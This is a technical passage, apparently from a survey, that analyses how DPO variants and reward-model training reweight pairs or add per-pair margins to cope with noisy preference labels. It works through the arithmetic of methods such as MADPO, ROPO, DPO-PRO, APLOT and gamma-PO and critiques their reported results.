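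Setting a between 0 and 1 can offset random flips without going that far, but no single value is right for every pair. At a flip rate of 20%, the pair in the worked example needs a = 0.44 to return to 1.10. A pair with a true share of 0.55 needs 0.40, and one with a true share of 0.95 needs 0.59. With clean labels the right value is 0, and anything higher exaggerates every preference.

All of this assumes that the training program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the policy can reduce its loss by lowering the weight. With a = 1, the weighted loss on a pair is 0.35 at a gap of zero and 0.11 at a gap of 2, but only 0.03 at a gap of −5, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Cho and colleagues prevent this in PLC-DPO by stopping gradients through its mixing weights.

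### MADPO and the frozen reward model

Margin Adaptive DPO, or MADPO, takes its weights from a frozen reward model, so they can't feed on the policy's own growing gaps. Rho argues that close pairs are the informative ones and that easy pairs lead to overfitting. The method therefore uses a coefficient c that depends on the size of the frozen gap h. The coefficient is near c_max for tiny gaps, equals 1 at a threshold τ, and falls towards c_min, which is below 1, for large gaps. The pair's weight is

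w = σ(c·h)/σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise.

When a pair's gap is between −τ and τ, the weights of its two possible labels are in the ratio e^((c−1)h). The policy's gap then settles at log(q/(1−q)) + (c−1)h, which equals c·h if the reward model is right. With c = 4, the worked pair's gap rises from 1.10 to 4.39 and A's implied share from 0.75 to 0.99.

The table shows where this comes from by listing the weights for particular gaps. It uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, as in one of Rho's experiments. The other values, c_min = 0.5 and a transition sharpness (λ) of 1, are illustrative.

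| Frozen gap h | Coefficient c | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.02 |
| 1.10 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| −1.10 | 3.94 | 0.05 |
| −4 | 3.20 | 0.0002 |
| −6 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| −8 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

On the worked pair, Rho's method raises the weight of labels for A by about a third and cuts the weight of labels for B by 95%. So although Rho describes the method as amplifying hard pairs, most of its effect comes from nearly discarding labels that disagree with the reward model.

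When the estimated gap contradicts a label by more than τ, the pair returns to full weight, although these labels are the most likely to be wrong. Rho added this cap because the formula grows without limit for very negative gaps. Rho tested it by reversing the labels on 30% of the training pairs, chosen from those with large gaps. Gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the cap and stayed close to those of plain DPO with it. The cap keeps training stable, but it protects the policy from labels that the gap strongly contradicts no better than DPO does.

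Easy pairs are damped much less than the paper suggests. When the frozen gap h is positive, σ(c·h) is at least one half, so an easy pair keeps at least half its weight. The opposite label keeps a weight of 1, so damping can lower the best gap by at most log 2 (0.69). For h = 8 and c = 0.5, the best gap is 7.98, not the 4 given by the paper's formula, c·h. The paper gives this formula as the optimum for every pair, but its proof covers only pairs below the threshold.

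Amplification also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, because an error in h moves the target by c − 1 times the error. Suppose people slightly prefer A, with log-odds of 0.2, but the reward model scores the pair at −0.2. With c = 4, the policy's target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the policy is trained to prefer B.

Rho tested MADPO on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders. A win counted only if it chose the same summary both times. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 points against plain DPO, depending on the sampling temperature, and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO.

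The ablation fits the arithmetic above. Plain DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45% against the model before preference training. Damping alone raised this to 48 to 52%, and amplification alone to 80 to 83%. In a separate test, results were still improving at a c_max of 6, the highest Rho tried. Rho attributes the gain to aggressive learning from informative pairs, but removing disputed labels could produce the same gain, and the ablation doesn't include a run that only drops those labels. As Rho acknowledges, the evidence covers one model family and one task.

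### ROPO and the pairs with the highest loss

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the weighted loss over both the policy and the weights, instead of computing the weights from a formula. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of pairs the developer wants to keep.

For a fixed policy and a fixed total weight, the weighted loss is minimized by giving weight 1 to the pairs with the lowest loss and 0 to the rest. A scheme that allows partial weights therefore still ends up dropping pairs. ROPO alternates between training the policy and dropping the pairs with the highest loss. It also samples new responses to make up for the information lost with the dropped prompts.

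If every pair were like the worked pair, dropping the worst fifth of the data would remove 20 of every 25 labels for B. The remaining labels would favor A by 75 to 5, and the gap would settle at log 15, or 2.71. Selective DPO filters similarly, but it scores pairs with policies that never trained on them.

Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's own loss sorts pairs poorly before training has converged. Take one correctly labeled pair and one flipped pair, and let P₁ and P₂ be the true shares of people who would choose the better response in each. If η is the flip rate, the correct label is certain to have the lower loss only when the policy's probabilities are within

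δ < (1−2η)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

of their final values. With shares of 0.60 and a flip rate of 30%, δ has to be under 4 percentage points. For two pairs like the worked one, the limit is 15 points at a 20% flip rate and 5 points at 40%. Filtering by loss partway through training is thus least reliable on close pairs and noisy data.

They replace DPO's pull, 1 − σ(Δ), with

[4α/(1+α)²] · (1−σ(Δ)) · (1 + α·σ(Δ)),

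where α is at least 1 and the first factor keeps the maximum at 1. With α = 5, the pull is 0.78 at a gap of −2, 0.97 at zero and 0.36 at 2, compared with 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 under DPO. The paper says that this loss suppresses pairs with high uncertainty, by which it means pairs where the policy contradicts the label. Pairs near a tie, which are uncertain in the ordinary sense, get almost the largest pull.

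The last factor, 1 + α·σ(Δ), rises with agreement, so ROPO's loss has the same side effect as the other agreement weights. With α = 5 and before any filtering, the worked pair's gap settles at 2.51 and the implied share at 0.92. As α grows, the loss approaches the a = 1 case, where the gap grows without limit.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on three datasets with 7-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 2 models. They report that flipping 40% of the labels lowered its win rate by no more than 4%. Cho and colleagues independently tested ROPO on UltraFeedback, with the same training budget for each method. On average across their seven benchmarks, ROPO beat plain DPO 59.3% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 60.0% with the smaller Phi-2. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods were about even, with ROPO winning 51.3%. As with PLC-DPO, the size of the gain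 depends on the judge. On the 80 Vicuna questions, the larger Qwen model trained with ROPO won 71.9% of comparisons when judged by Skywork's reward model and 55.0% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### PACMR-DPO and paraphrased prompts

Qu and colleagues' method, PACMR-DPO, learns how closely the weights should follow agreement. Its small network takes the difference Δ and the sum of the policy's two implicit rewards and outputs two numbers, a and b, which set the pair's weight as σ(aΔ + b). Li and colleagues needed pairs with clean labels to train their network. PACMR-DPO checks instead whether the policy keeps the same preference when the prompt is reworded:

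1. Weight a batch of training pairs and make a trial update to the policy.
2. Have the updated policy compare the responses in another batch, ignoring the labels. Keep the pairs where it gives one response a probability of at least 0.60, and record that response as its choice.
3. Translate the prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses alone, and measure the probability of the recorded choices under the new prompts.
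4. Adjust the network to give more weight to training pairs whose updates raise that probability.
5. Recompute the weights and make the real update.

For step 4, Qu and colleagues shift the policy's parameters slightly in each direction and compare the training losses. This avoids the usual approach of differentiating through the trial update, which takes a lot of memory.

Consistency is weak evidence that a preference is correct. A policy that has learned to prefer long answers will still prefer them when the prompt is reworded. The signal also increases with the policy's confidence, because the probability in step 3 rises when the gap widens in the direction already chosen. This probably gives more weight to pairs whose labels match the policy's preference.

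In the tests, a Llama 2 model trained for one pass over the flipped summarization or dialogue data. GPT-5.1 then compared its responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO. The comparison methods included Dr. DPO, which trains against a pessimistic variation of the data and comes from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). The table gives win rates in percent.

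| | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Fixed weight σ(Δ) | 55.0 | 61.5 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| Learned weight, clean labels | 52.8 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 73.4 | 39.0 |
| Learned weight, paraphrases | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

Ties count against the win rate, so a rate below 50% can still mean an improvement. For example, in the last column, PACMR-DPO won 40.6% of comparisons and lost 16.6%.

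The fixed weight is the a = 1 case, in which the gap should grow without limit. It still beat plain DPO in every setting, probably because training started from a gap of zero and lasted only one pass, too short for the growth to do much harm. Learning the weight added up to 12 points, but it added nothing on summaries with 30% of labels flipped.

Paraphrases did about as well as clean labels, and Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may represent the data poorly. PACMR-DPO's lead also depends partly on the 0.60 threshold, which Qu and colleagues chose after comparing three values. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, thresholds of 0.55 and 0.70 gave win rates of 54.6% and 50.9%, both below Dr. DPO's.

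### Training against the worst plausible share

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model on whichever distribution, among those close to the training data, gives the highest loss. Dr. DPO brought the idea to DPO, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains against a set of possible preference models. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object that if the whole data distribution varies, the worst case can put weight on unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the preference share.

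DPO-PRO starts from an estimated share q and allows any share p for which (p−q)² is at most ρ·q(1−q). The constant ρ sets how far p can stray. The worst case always goes against the policy. If the policy favors A, the training target for A drops to

q − √(ρ·q(1−q)), or to zero if that is negative.

For the worked pair, ρ = 0.03 lowers the target from 0.75 to 0.675 and the gap from 1.10 to 0.73. With ρ = 0.1, the gap falls to 0.46. This gives labels for A less weight and labels for B more, the reverse of what an agreement weight does. Close pairs can become exact ties. For example, if people split 60 to 40 and ρ is 0.1, the worst case always favors the response the policy doesn't favor, so the best gap is zero.

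The adjustment is largest near an even split and is zero when q is 0 or 1. With one hard label per pair, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to DPO, so it needs preference shares from several annotators, a judge model or a reward model. Kim and colleagues also suggest smoothing hard labels, but then the adjustment is equally strong on every pair.

Their experiments mixed each share with its reverse, so that a fraction α of the preference pointed the wrong way. Random flips shrink the gap, and DPO-PRO shrinks it further. With α = 0.3, the worked pair's log-odds fall to 0.41, and ρ = 0.03 lowers the gap to 0.06. With α = 0.6, the labels favor the wrong response, so shrinking the gap to zero helps.

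The results mostly fit this. The paper reports that DPO-PRO beat its rivals at every noise level on the metrics based on a reward model, but this is not true in its own table at α = 0.3, where Dr. DPO had a win rate of 29.1%, plain DPO 28.2%, and DPO-PRO at most 27.8%. With α = 0.6, DPO-PRO led with 24.1%, against 21.8% for plain DPO. A second test, in which models wrote reward functions for a maternal health program, is hard to interpret because DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean preferences to 63.9% with noisy ones, which suggests a large random error.

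### Two meanings of a hard pair

MADPO amplifies hard pairs and Selective DPO drops them, but they define "hard" differently. In MADPO, a hard pair has a small reward gap in either direction. In Selective DPO, it has a high held-out loss, which usually means a negative gap. When τ is 7, a pair with a gap of −4 is hard by both definitions. Selective DPO would probably drop it, and MADPO gives it a weight of 0.0002.

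MADPO and DPO-PRO disagree mainly about close pairs whose labels the model accepts. For the worked pair, which has a gap of 1.10, MADPO with c = 4 aims for a gap of 4.39, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.03 aims for 0.73. MADPO's larger target suits a developer who wants the policy to produce the majority's choice as often as possible. DPO-PRO's smaller target limits the damage if the estimate favors the wrong response, and it keeps the policy from treating a three-to-one preference as nearly certain. Both papers report win rates, which rise when a policy produces the majority's choice but don't measure whether its confidence matches how many people agree.

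## Giving each pair its own margin

A margin acts directly on the gap, whereas weights change it indirectly by making some labels pull harder than others. With a margin, the chosen response has to win by a set amount before the pull on the pair drops to one half. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, annotators rated how strong their preferences were, and those ratings set the margins for training the reward models. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margins improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose responses were easy to tell apart.

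Ratings take extra work to collect, and most public datasets contain only binary choices. Annotators also use rating scales inconsistently, even when they agree on which response is better. Most later work therefore estimates the margin with a model.

### The loss with a margin

With a margin m, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(Δ − m),

and the pull becomes 1 − σ(Δ − m), which is the same as σ(m − Δ). The margin slides the whole curve along by m, so a pair with a gap of 2 and a margin of 1 trains like a pair with a gap of 1 and no margin. At a gap of zero, a margin of 1 raises the pull from 0.50 to 0.73. At a gap of 2, it raises the pull from 0.12 to 0.27, so the pair keeps training after the model has ordered it correctly. A negative margin does the opposite and lets the label off lightly.

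Wang and colleagues proposed using the ensemble mean gap μ̂ as the margin, which gives each pair its own. But both Fudan papers print the loss, in equation 6, as

−[log σ(Δ) − μ̂],

with the margin outside the logarithm. There it is a constant. It raises the loss by μ̂, but its derivative with respect to Δ is zero, so the model trains exactly as it would without a margin. The November paper explains that larger margins produce larger losses and thereby push the two scores further apart. As printed, the equation gives the larger losses without the push. The margin belongs inside, as in −log σ(Δ − μ̂), and the explanation suggests that this is what the group meant.

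It is less clear which loss they used in training. With the signed margin inside the logarithm, the pair about studying for a test, where μ̂ is −5.86, would give a gradient of only 0.003 with respect to the reward gap when that gap is zero. This training should resist bad labels about as well as training on flipped labels. Yet the group's margin-only reward model overfit the noise much as the ordinary model did. The printed equation would produce that result, and so might a margin that never goes below zero.

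However, the group also reports that a margin on all the data clearly improved the reward model, and concludes that margins almost always help. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, a margin alone brought only a minor gain, which the group attributes to the differences there already being large. Margins worked much better when combined with soft labels. The results are shown as training curves without error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The group released its training code, which is worth checking to see where the margin is applied before reusing the method.

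### Counting the ensemble twice

Suppose that the margin is inside the logarithm and equals the ensemble's signed mean gap. On the worked pair, let Δ be A's lead and μ̂ the ensemble's estimate of it. A label for A has the loss −log σ(Δ − μ̂). For a label for B, both the gap and the margin change sign, so the loss is −log σ(−Δ + μ̂). The average is

−[q·log σ(Δ − μ̂) + (1−q)·log σ(−(Δ − μ̂))].

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with Δ − μ̂ in place of Δ, so its minimum is where Δ − μ̂ equals the log-odds of the labels:

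Δ = μ̂ + log(q/(1−q)).

A calibrated ensemble has already learned the log-odds from these labels, and the new model adds them again, which squares the odds. On the worked pair, the gap goes from 1.10 to 2.20, and the odds go from three to one to nine to one.

Using μ̂ in a soft label avoids this, because the second model's best gap is then μ̂ itself. A margin inside the logarithm would make the gap twice as large. Wang and colleagues switched to the soft label in their November paper and describe it as keeping the gap near the adaptive margin.

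Setting negative margins to zero reduces the double counting only slightly. Labels for A then have a margin of 1.10 and labels for B have none, and the gap settles at 1.98. Flipping the disputed labels first leaves no finite optimum for the gap, with or without margins.

A fixed margin applies to whichever response the annotator picked. The average loss on the worked pair is smallest when

q·σ(m − Δ) = (1−q)·σ(m + Δ).

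With a margin of 1, this gives a gap of 1.78, which implies that 86 people in 100 prefer A. The next table compares the best gaps for three preference shares, assuming a calibrated ensemble.

| True share for A | No margin | Fixed margin of 1 | Margin set to the ensemble's signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

An exact tie stays at zero in every column. With one label per pair, a model approaches these values only to the extent that it generalizes from similar pairs.

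### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so doubling the gap in the worked pair from 1.10 to 2.20 does not change a reward model's accuracy.

Margins can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the final gap. Most reward models train for only one or two passes over the data and never reach the optimum. A positive margin increases the gradient from every label, much like a higher learning rate. The increase varies between pairs, so it also changes which ones the network fits best when it can't fit them all. A signed margin from an ensemble shrinks the gradient from labels the ensemble disagrees with. On the worked pair, at a gap of zero, the gradient has size 0.25 for a label of B and 0.75 for a label of A.

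A policy trained on the scores does respond to their size. Under the usual RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(Δ/β). When β is 0.1, that factor is about 59,000 at the calibrated gap of 1.10, as in DPO, but about 55 million at 1.78 and 3.5 billion at 2.20.

If the ensemble is calibrated, using its signed gap as the margin exactly doubles every reward gap, and doubling β restores the original policy. Changing β can't undo the effect of a fixed margin, because a fixed margin multiplies the reward gaps of weak preferences by a larger factor than those of strong ones. In the table, a margin of 1 multiplies the gap by 1.84 at a share of 0.55 and by 1.32 at 0.95. A policy trained on those scores gives weak preferences more weight relative to strong ones than people do.

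Reward models also become harder to compare. Wang and colleagues point out that their models score on different ranges, so the absolute rewards their policies earned can't be compared. They also trained those policies without the penalty for drift, so there was no β to adjust to offset a change of scale.

### Margins for pairs below the batch average

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 grade a subset of Anthropic's HH data into four levels of preference, from "distinctly superior" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. They then trained a reward model with margins set by the grades. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the graded set and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set.

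To avoid the grading, they then took the margin from the model being trained. For each batch, they computed the average reward gap, μ_B. Pairs with a gap below μ_B get μ_B as their margin, and pairs above it keep the ordinary loss. Within a batch, every pair that gets a margin therefore gets the same one. These are the pairs on which the model is less confident, although the paper describes the method as based on reward confidence.

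Suppose the batch average is 1. A pair with a gap of 0.1 pulls with a strength of 0.71 instead of 0.48, and a pair with a gap of −2 pulls with a strength of 0.95 instead of 0.88. The pull drops abruptly at the threshold, from 0.50 for a pair just below the average to 0.27 for one just above it.

The rule moves the worked pair's gap in the opposite direction from the ensemble margin. If the whole batch is made up of such pairs, labels for A are above the average and labels for B are below it, so only the minority labels get a margin. If the batch average is treated as a constant in the gradient, the gap settles at 0.99, slightly below the calibrated 1.10.

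Qin and colleagues tested this on six human preference datasets with five models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters, training each for one pass. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons. The average gain was 1.0 percentage point and the median 0.7. The largest gain was on HH with the smallest model, Pythia-410M, whose accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.2%. With the largest model, Llama-7B-chat, HH accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.0%.

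All thirty comparisons showed gains, which is hard to put down to luck even though the paper gives no error bars. But many of the gains are small for test sets of this size. The OpenAssistant test set has 952 pairs, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that margins speed up training. The weakest model gained the most, and it was probably undertrained after one pass at a low learning rate. The paper doesn't include a run with no margin and a higher learning rate, which would have tested this.

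### APLOT and optimal transport

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, also give larger margins to hard pairs, but they measure difficulty in two ways. A pair is hard if its two responses are similar in meaning or if the reward model scores them close together. They combine the two measures using optimal transport, a method for matching one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. For a batch of N pairs, the procedure is:

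1. Score every response and take the network's internal representation of it from the last layer.
2. For each chosen response i and each rejected response j in the batch, compute the cost C_ij = γ·S_ij + (1−γ)·(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)). S_ij is the cosine similarity of the two representations, r_i and r_j are the scores, and γ is best at about 0.5.
3. Find the transport plan T, a grid of N × N weights that matches chosen to rejected responses at the lowest total cost. Each row and each column adds up to 1/N, and an entropy term spreads the weight over several matches.
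4. Set the margin of pair i to Σ_j T_ij·C_ij, and train on −log σ(Δ − m).

In this design, most of the N rejected responses answer other prompts, so a pair's margin depends only partly on its own rejected response. The cost also compares scores across prompts, which the training loss never does. Adding 5 to the scores of both responses to one prompt leaves the loss on that pair unchanged, but it changes the costs of matching them with responses to other prompts. Because the plan favors low-cost matches, the margin reflects the rejected responses that are easiest to tell apart from the chosen one.

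The size of the margins is also puzzling. No cost exceeds 1 and each row of the plan adds up to 1/N, so by these formulas no margin exceeds 1/N. For a batch of 16, that limit is 0.06, which would raise the pull at a gap of zero from 0.50 to 0.52. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version, PointMargin, which skips the transport plan and adds up the costs. With an average cost of 0.5, its margin for the same batch would be 8. Both versions learned faster than the baselines and finished with higher accuracy. Either the training program rescales the margins, or margins that differ more than a hundredfold both help. If the second is true, it would be hard to credit the matching for the improvement.

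The main test used a small Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. The table gives accuracy in percent. HHH Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 68.8 | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 66.1 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |

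The gains over a fixed margin are large, but Li and colleagues copied the baseline figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the baselines, so other differences in training may contribute. A larger Llama 3.1 model trained with APLOT on the Skywork preference data scored 92.1% on RewardBench. A Llama 3.1 reward model of the same size, listed as a Bradley-Terry model, scored 91.8%, and Skywork's own model scored 92.5%. Training the finished Skywork model further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4%.

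Li and colleagues also added 20% random label noise to 20,000 training pairs. On Unified Feedback, APLOT scored 71.8%, the ordinary model 71.5% and the fixed margin 70.4%, but these differences are too small to be reliable with an evaluation set of 1,000 pairs. Most of APLOT's advantage over the ordinary model came from HHH Alignment, where it scored 81.8% against 72.9%.

### γ-PO and the queue of recent gaps

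*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives larger margins to clear pairs. Sun, Wu and colleagues regard pairs with small gaps as ambiguous and likely to be noisy, so they think those pairs should have less influence. Their method, γ-PO, adds the margins when training the policy itself. It works with DPO or with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and subtracts a fixed margin γ₀ from every gap.

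γ-PO keeps the average margin at γ₀ but divides it unequally. It chooses the margins γᵢ to make the average loss −log σ(Δᵢ − γᵢ) as small as possible, plus a penalty, with strength τ, for departing from equal margins. Raising a margin costs little on a pair that already has a wide gap, so the clear pairs end up with more. A single batch is too small to show how gaps are distributed, so the method also keeps a queue of recent gaps and computes the margins over 256 of them at a time. The extra computation lengthens training by less than 1%.

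How unequal the margins can become follows from the formulas in the paper's appendix. At the minimum, the quantity

γ₀·σ(γᵢ − Δᵢ) + τ·log(γᵢ/γ₀)

is the same for every pair. The first term is always between 0 and γ₀, so the logarithms of any two margins can differ by at most γ₀/τ. For Llama 3, Sun and colleagues used γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which limits the largest margin to 4% above the smallest. The limit is 1.5% for their Mistral model, 2.5% for Gemma 2 and 11% for Qwen 2.5. If the program follows these formulas, γ-PO is nearly a fixed margin. A fixed margin of 0.4 would put the worked pair's gap at 1.33, and a spread of 4% would move that by about 0.01.

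The reported gains are larger than this would suggest. Sun and colleagues averaged three win rates for each policy, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of 500 prompts. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the average by 5.8 points for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and Gemma, and 2.1 for Mistral. The gains rise with the permitted spread, which is some evidence that the unequal margins matter. Tuning may also explain some of the gains. For plain SimPO, Sun and colleagues searched over margins from 0.3 to 1.0, but for Mistral γ-PO used an average margin of 0.15, which is below that range. The headline improvement of 4.4% over the best rival method is relative, and amounts to about 1.5 percentage points.

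Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO acts as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with more smoothing where the gap is small. Their proof sets the two losses equal and solves for the smoothing rate ε. But smoothing the label of a correctly ordered pair raises its loss, while lowering its margin reduces it. For a pair with a gap of 0.2 whose margin drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the formula gives a rate of −23%, and a negative rate is not smoothing. The practical conclusion still holds in part, because a smaller margin does reduce the gradient from a close pair.

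To test resistance to noise, they flipped labels at random before training the Mistral model. SimPO's average fell from 26.9 with no flips to 23.1 with 20% of the labels flipped, and γ-PO's fell from 29.0 to 24.7. γ-PO still scored higher, but its average fell slightly more.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues return to human judgment, but instead of giving a rating, an annotator only has to look at two comparison pairs and decide which preference is stronger. They call this a preference over preferences. For example, most people's preference for the refusal to give out a singer's home address would probably be stronger than their preference between the two replies about a running routine.

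The answer sets a lower bound. If the policy currently has a gap of 0.3 on the running pair, the gap on the address pair should be at least 0.3. The loss is therefore

−log σ(Δ_strong − m), with m = Δ_weak, limited to the range from 0 to a chosen maximum.

Training treats m as a constant, because otherwise the policy could reduce its loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. The method also limits the margins, because margins taken from the policy's own gaps can grow as those gaps grow. Without a limit, the loss fluctuated and could explode. As a further precaution, the method takes the margins from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

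Two comparisons for each pair in the dataset were enough, and performance fell when there were many more. Chittepu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the comparisons. Random sampling draws two pairs and trains on whichever is stronger, so the strongest preferences appear often and the weakest almost never. Iterative sampling looks for weaker pairs to compare with each pair, so that every pair is the stronger one equally often.

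The main experiments used no human annotators. The strength labels came either from scores that language models had given to UltraFeedback responses or directly from GPT-4.1-mini. The experiments therefore test the training method with such labels, but not whether annotators find the question easier to answer than a rating scale, or answer it more consistently.

The table gives results, averaged over six runs, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on the UltraFeedback scores. The correlation measures how well the policy's gaps rank the pairs by their score differences. The win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

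| | Accuracy on test pairs (%) | Rank correlation with score differences | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no margin | 71.2 | 0.30 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 0.30 | 54.9 |
| Margin set to the score difference | 71.9 | 0.35 | 61.3 |
| Pair weight set to the score difference | 72.1 | 0.35 | 53.7 |
| Stronger-preference labels, random | 71.1 | 0.37 | 62.4 |
| Stronger-preference labels, iterative | 80.0 | 0.37 | 57.8 |

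The fixed margin changed accuracy by at most a tenth of a point, but it changed the policy enough to affect the judge's assessments. The third and fourth rows use the same information about strength, which improved the policy's responses only a little as a weight but considerably as a margin. An earlier study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), found that weighting worked better than a margin for training reward models, so the better choice may depend on which model is being trained.

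With 5,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4.1-mini, random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the score margins. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of plain DPO's, and all the methods were within a point of one another on RewardBench. The benefit therefore showed up in the policy's responses and not in how well it ranked other pairs.

### Clear pairs or hard ones

These methods differ in which pairs they give a large margin. The next table shows the pull on three pairs when the model's gap matches the ensemble's and the batch average is 1.

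| | Clear pair, gap 3 | Close pair, gap 0.1 | Disputed pair, gap −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Batch average, for pairs below it | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble's signed gap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ensemble margin gives the three pairs equal influence, which multiplies the clear pair's influence by ten and nearly halves the disputed pair's. The batch-average rule adds influence to pairs where the model is least confident in the label or favors the other response.

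The case for large margins on hard pairs depends on why their gaps are small. Qin et al. and Li et al. both treat gaps clustered near zero as a sign that the reward model has failed to tell good responses from bad. That may be true of a small model early in training. But annotators of HH-style data often disagree, so a calibrated model should give many pairs small gaps. If a pair is close because people split evenly, a large margin trains the model to strongly prefer whichever response the single annotator happened to choose, and it reinforces the error if that label is wrong.

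Large margins on clear pairs avoid both problems, but they focus training on pairs the model already ranks correctly. They also depend more on the estimate, because a mislabeled pair that is wrongly estimated to be clear pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

The two sampling schemes of Chittepu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Iterative sampling, which draws weak preferences as often as strong ones, raised accuracy by almost 9 points over plain DPO. The gain came from weak preferences, while accuracy on the strongest ones fell. Random sampling, which favors strong preferences, did not change accuracy but produced the better policy. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the iterative version overfits noisy weak preferences. They support this with a bound on generalization error that grows with √(Σ 1/mᵢ²), where mᵢ is the margin of training pair i. In that sum,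 one pair with a margin of 0.1 counts as much as a hundred pairs with a margin of 1.

The accuracy gain was also narrow. On RewardBench, iterative sampling scored 76.7% overall, compared with 75.5% for plain DPO and 78.9% for random sampling. Iterative sampling was 12 points better than plain DPO on ordinary chat and 6 points worse on reasoning.

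## When the estimate repeats the model's own errors

Flipping, reweighting and margins all use a model's estimate to change how much a person's label counts. A reward model learns from those same labels, but its estimate is often more accurate than a single label because annotators' random mistakes cancel when the model pools many labels. The estimate fails when the mistakes share a pattern that the model can learn, or when the model has a bias of its own.

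### Why a model can outvote its labels

Suppose annotators pick the worse response 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the content of the responses. A model that predicts the preference for a pair from five similar pairs in effect pools five labels, and the majority of the five is wrong about 16% of the time. With 25 similar pairs, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. The model can therefore order a pair more reliably than the person who labeled it.

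Random label errors shrink the estimated gaps without reversing them. Luo and colleagues simulated this with a linear model whose true preferences they knew. They flipped between 10 and 40% of the labels at random and measured the angle between the fitted and true preferences, which is zero when the fit weights the features correctly relative to each other. Plain DPO was 22 degrees off on average, compared with 9 degrees on clean labels. The extra error came from noise, not bias, so it would shrink with more data. Methods that adjust for bad labels were still 21 to 22 degrees off. They estimated the size of the gaps more accurately but hardly changed the order of the pairs. When the errors are random, the sign of the estimate is trustworthy, but acting on it does little to improve the ranking.

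Models also tend to fit common patterns before exceptions. At the start of training, every pair pulls with a strength of 0.5. Among 100 similar pairs with 70 correct labels, the correct labels pull with a total strength of 35 and the wrong ones with 15, so the model moves towards the better responses. To fit one of the 30 wrong labels, it has to pick out some detail that sets that pair apart, and almost only that pair pushes it to do so. It therefore fits most exceptions late, often on repeated passes over the data. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that their reward models didn't rely too heavily on incorrect pairs because most pairs were normal.

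Outside judgments also support the estimate, as the Fudan group found when it compared its gaps with GPT-4's choices. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained small reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The predicted probabilities matched the annotators' choices well, including on summaries of news articles, which the models had never trained on.

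### Mistakes that follow a pattern

These methods depend on labeling mistakes being unrelated to the content. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which OpenAI researchers collected 60,000 comparisons between article summaries and ended up with a language model that copied the articles' opening sentences. The researchers explained that labelers short of time had preferred copied text because it was a quick way to be sure a summary was accurate. A reward model trained on such labels gives copied summaries high scores, so its estimates agree with the hurried labels and conflict with those of annotators who read the article.

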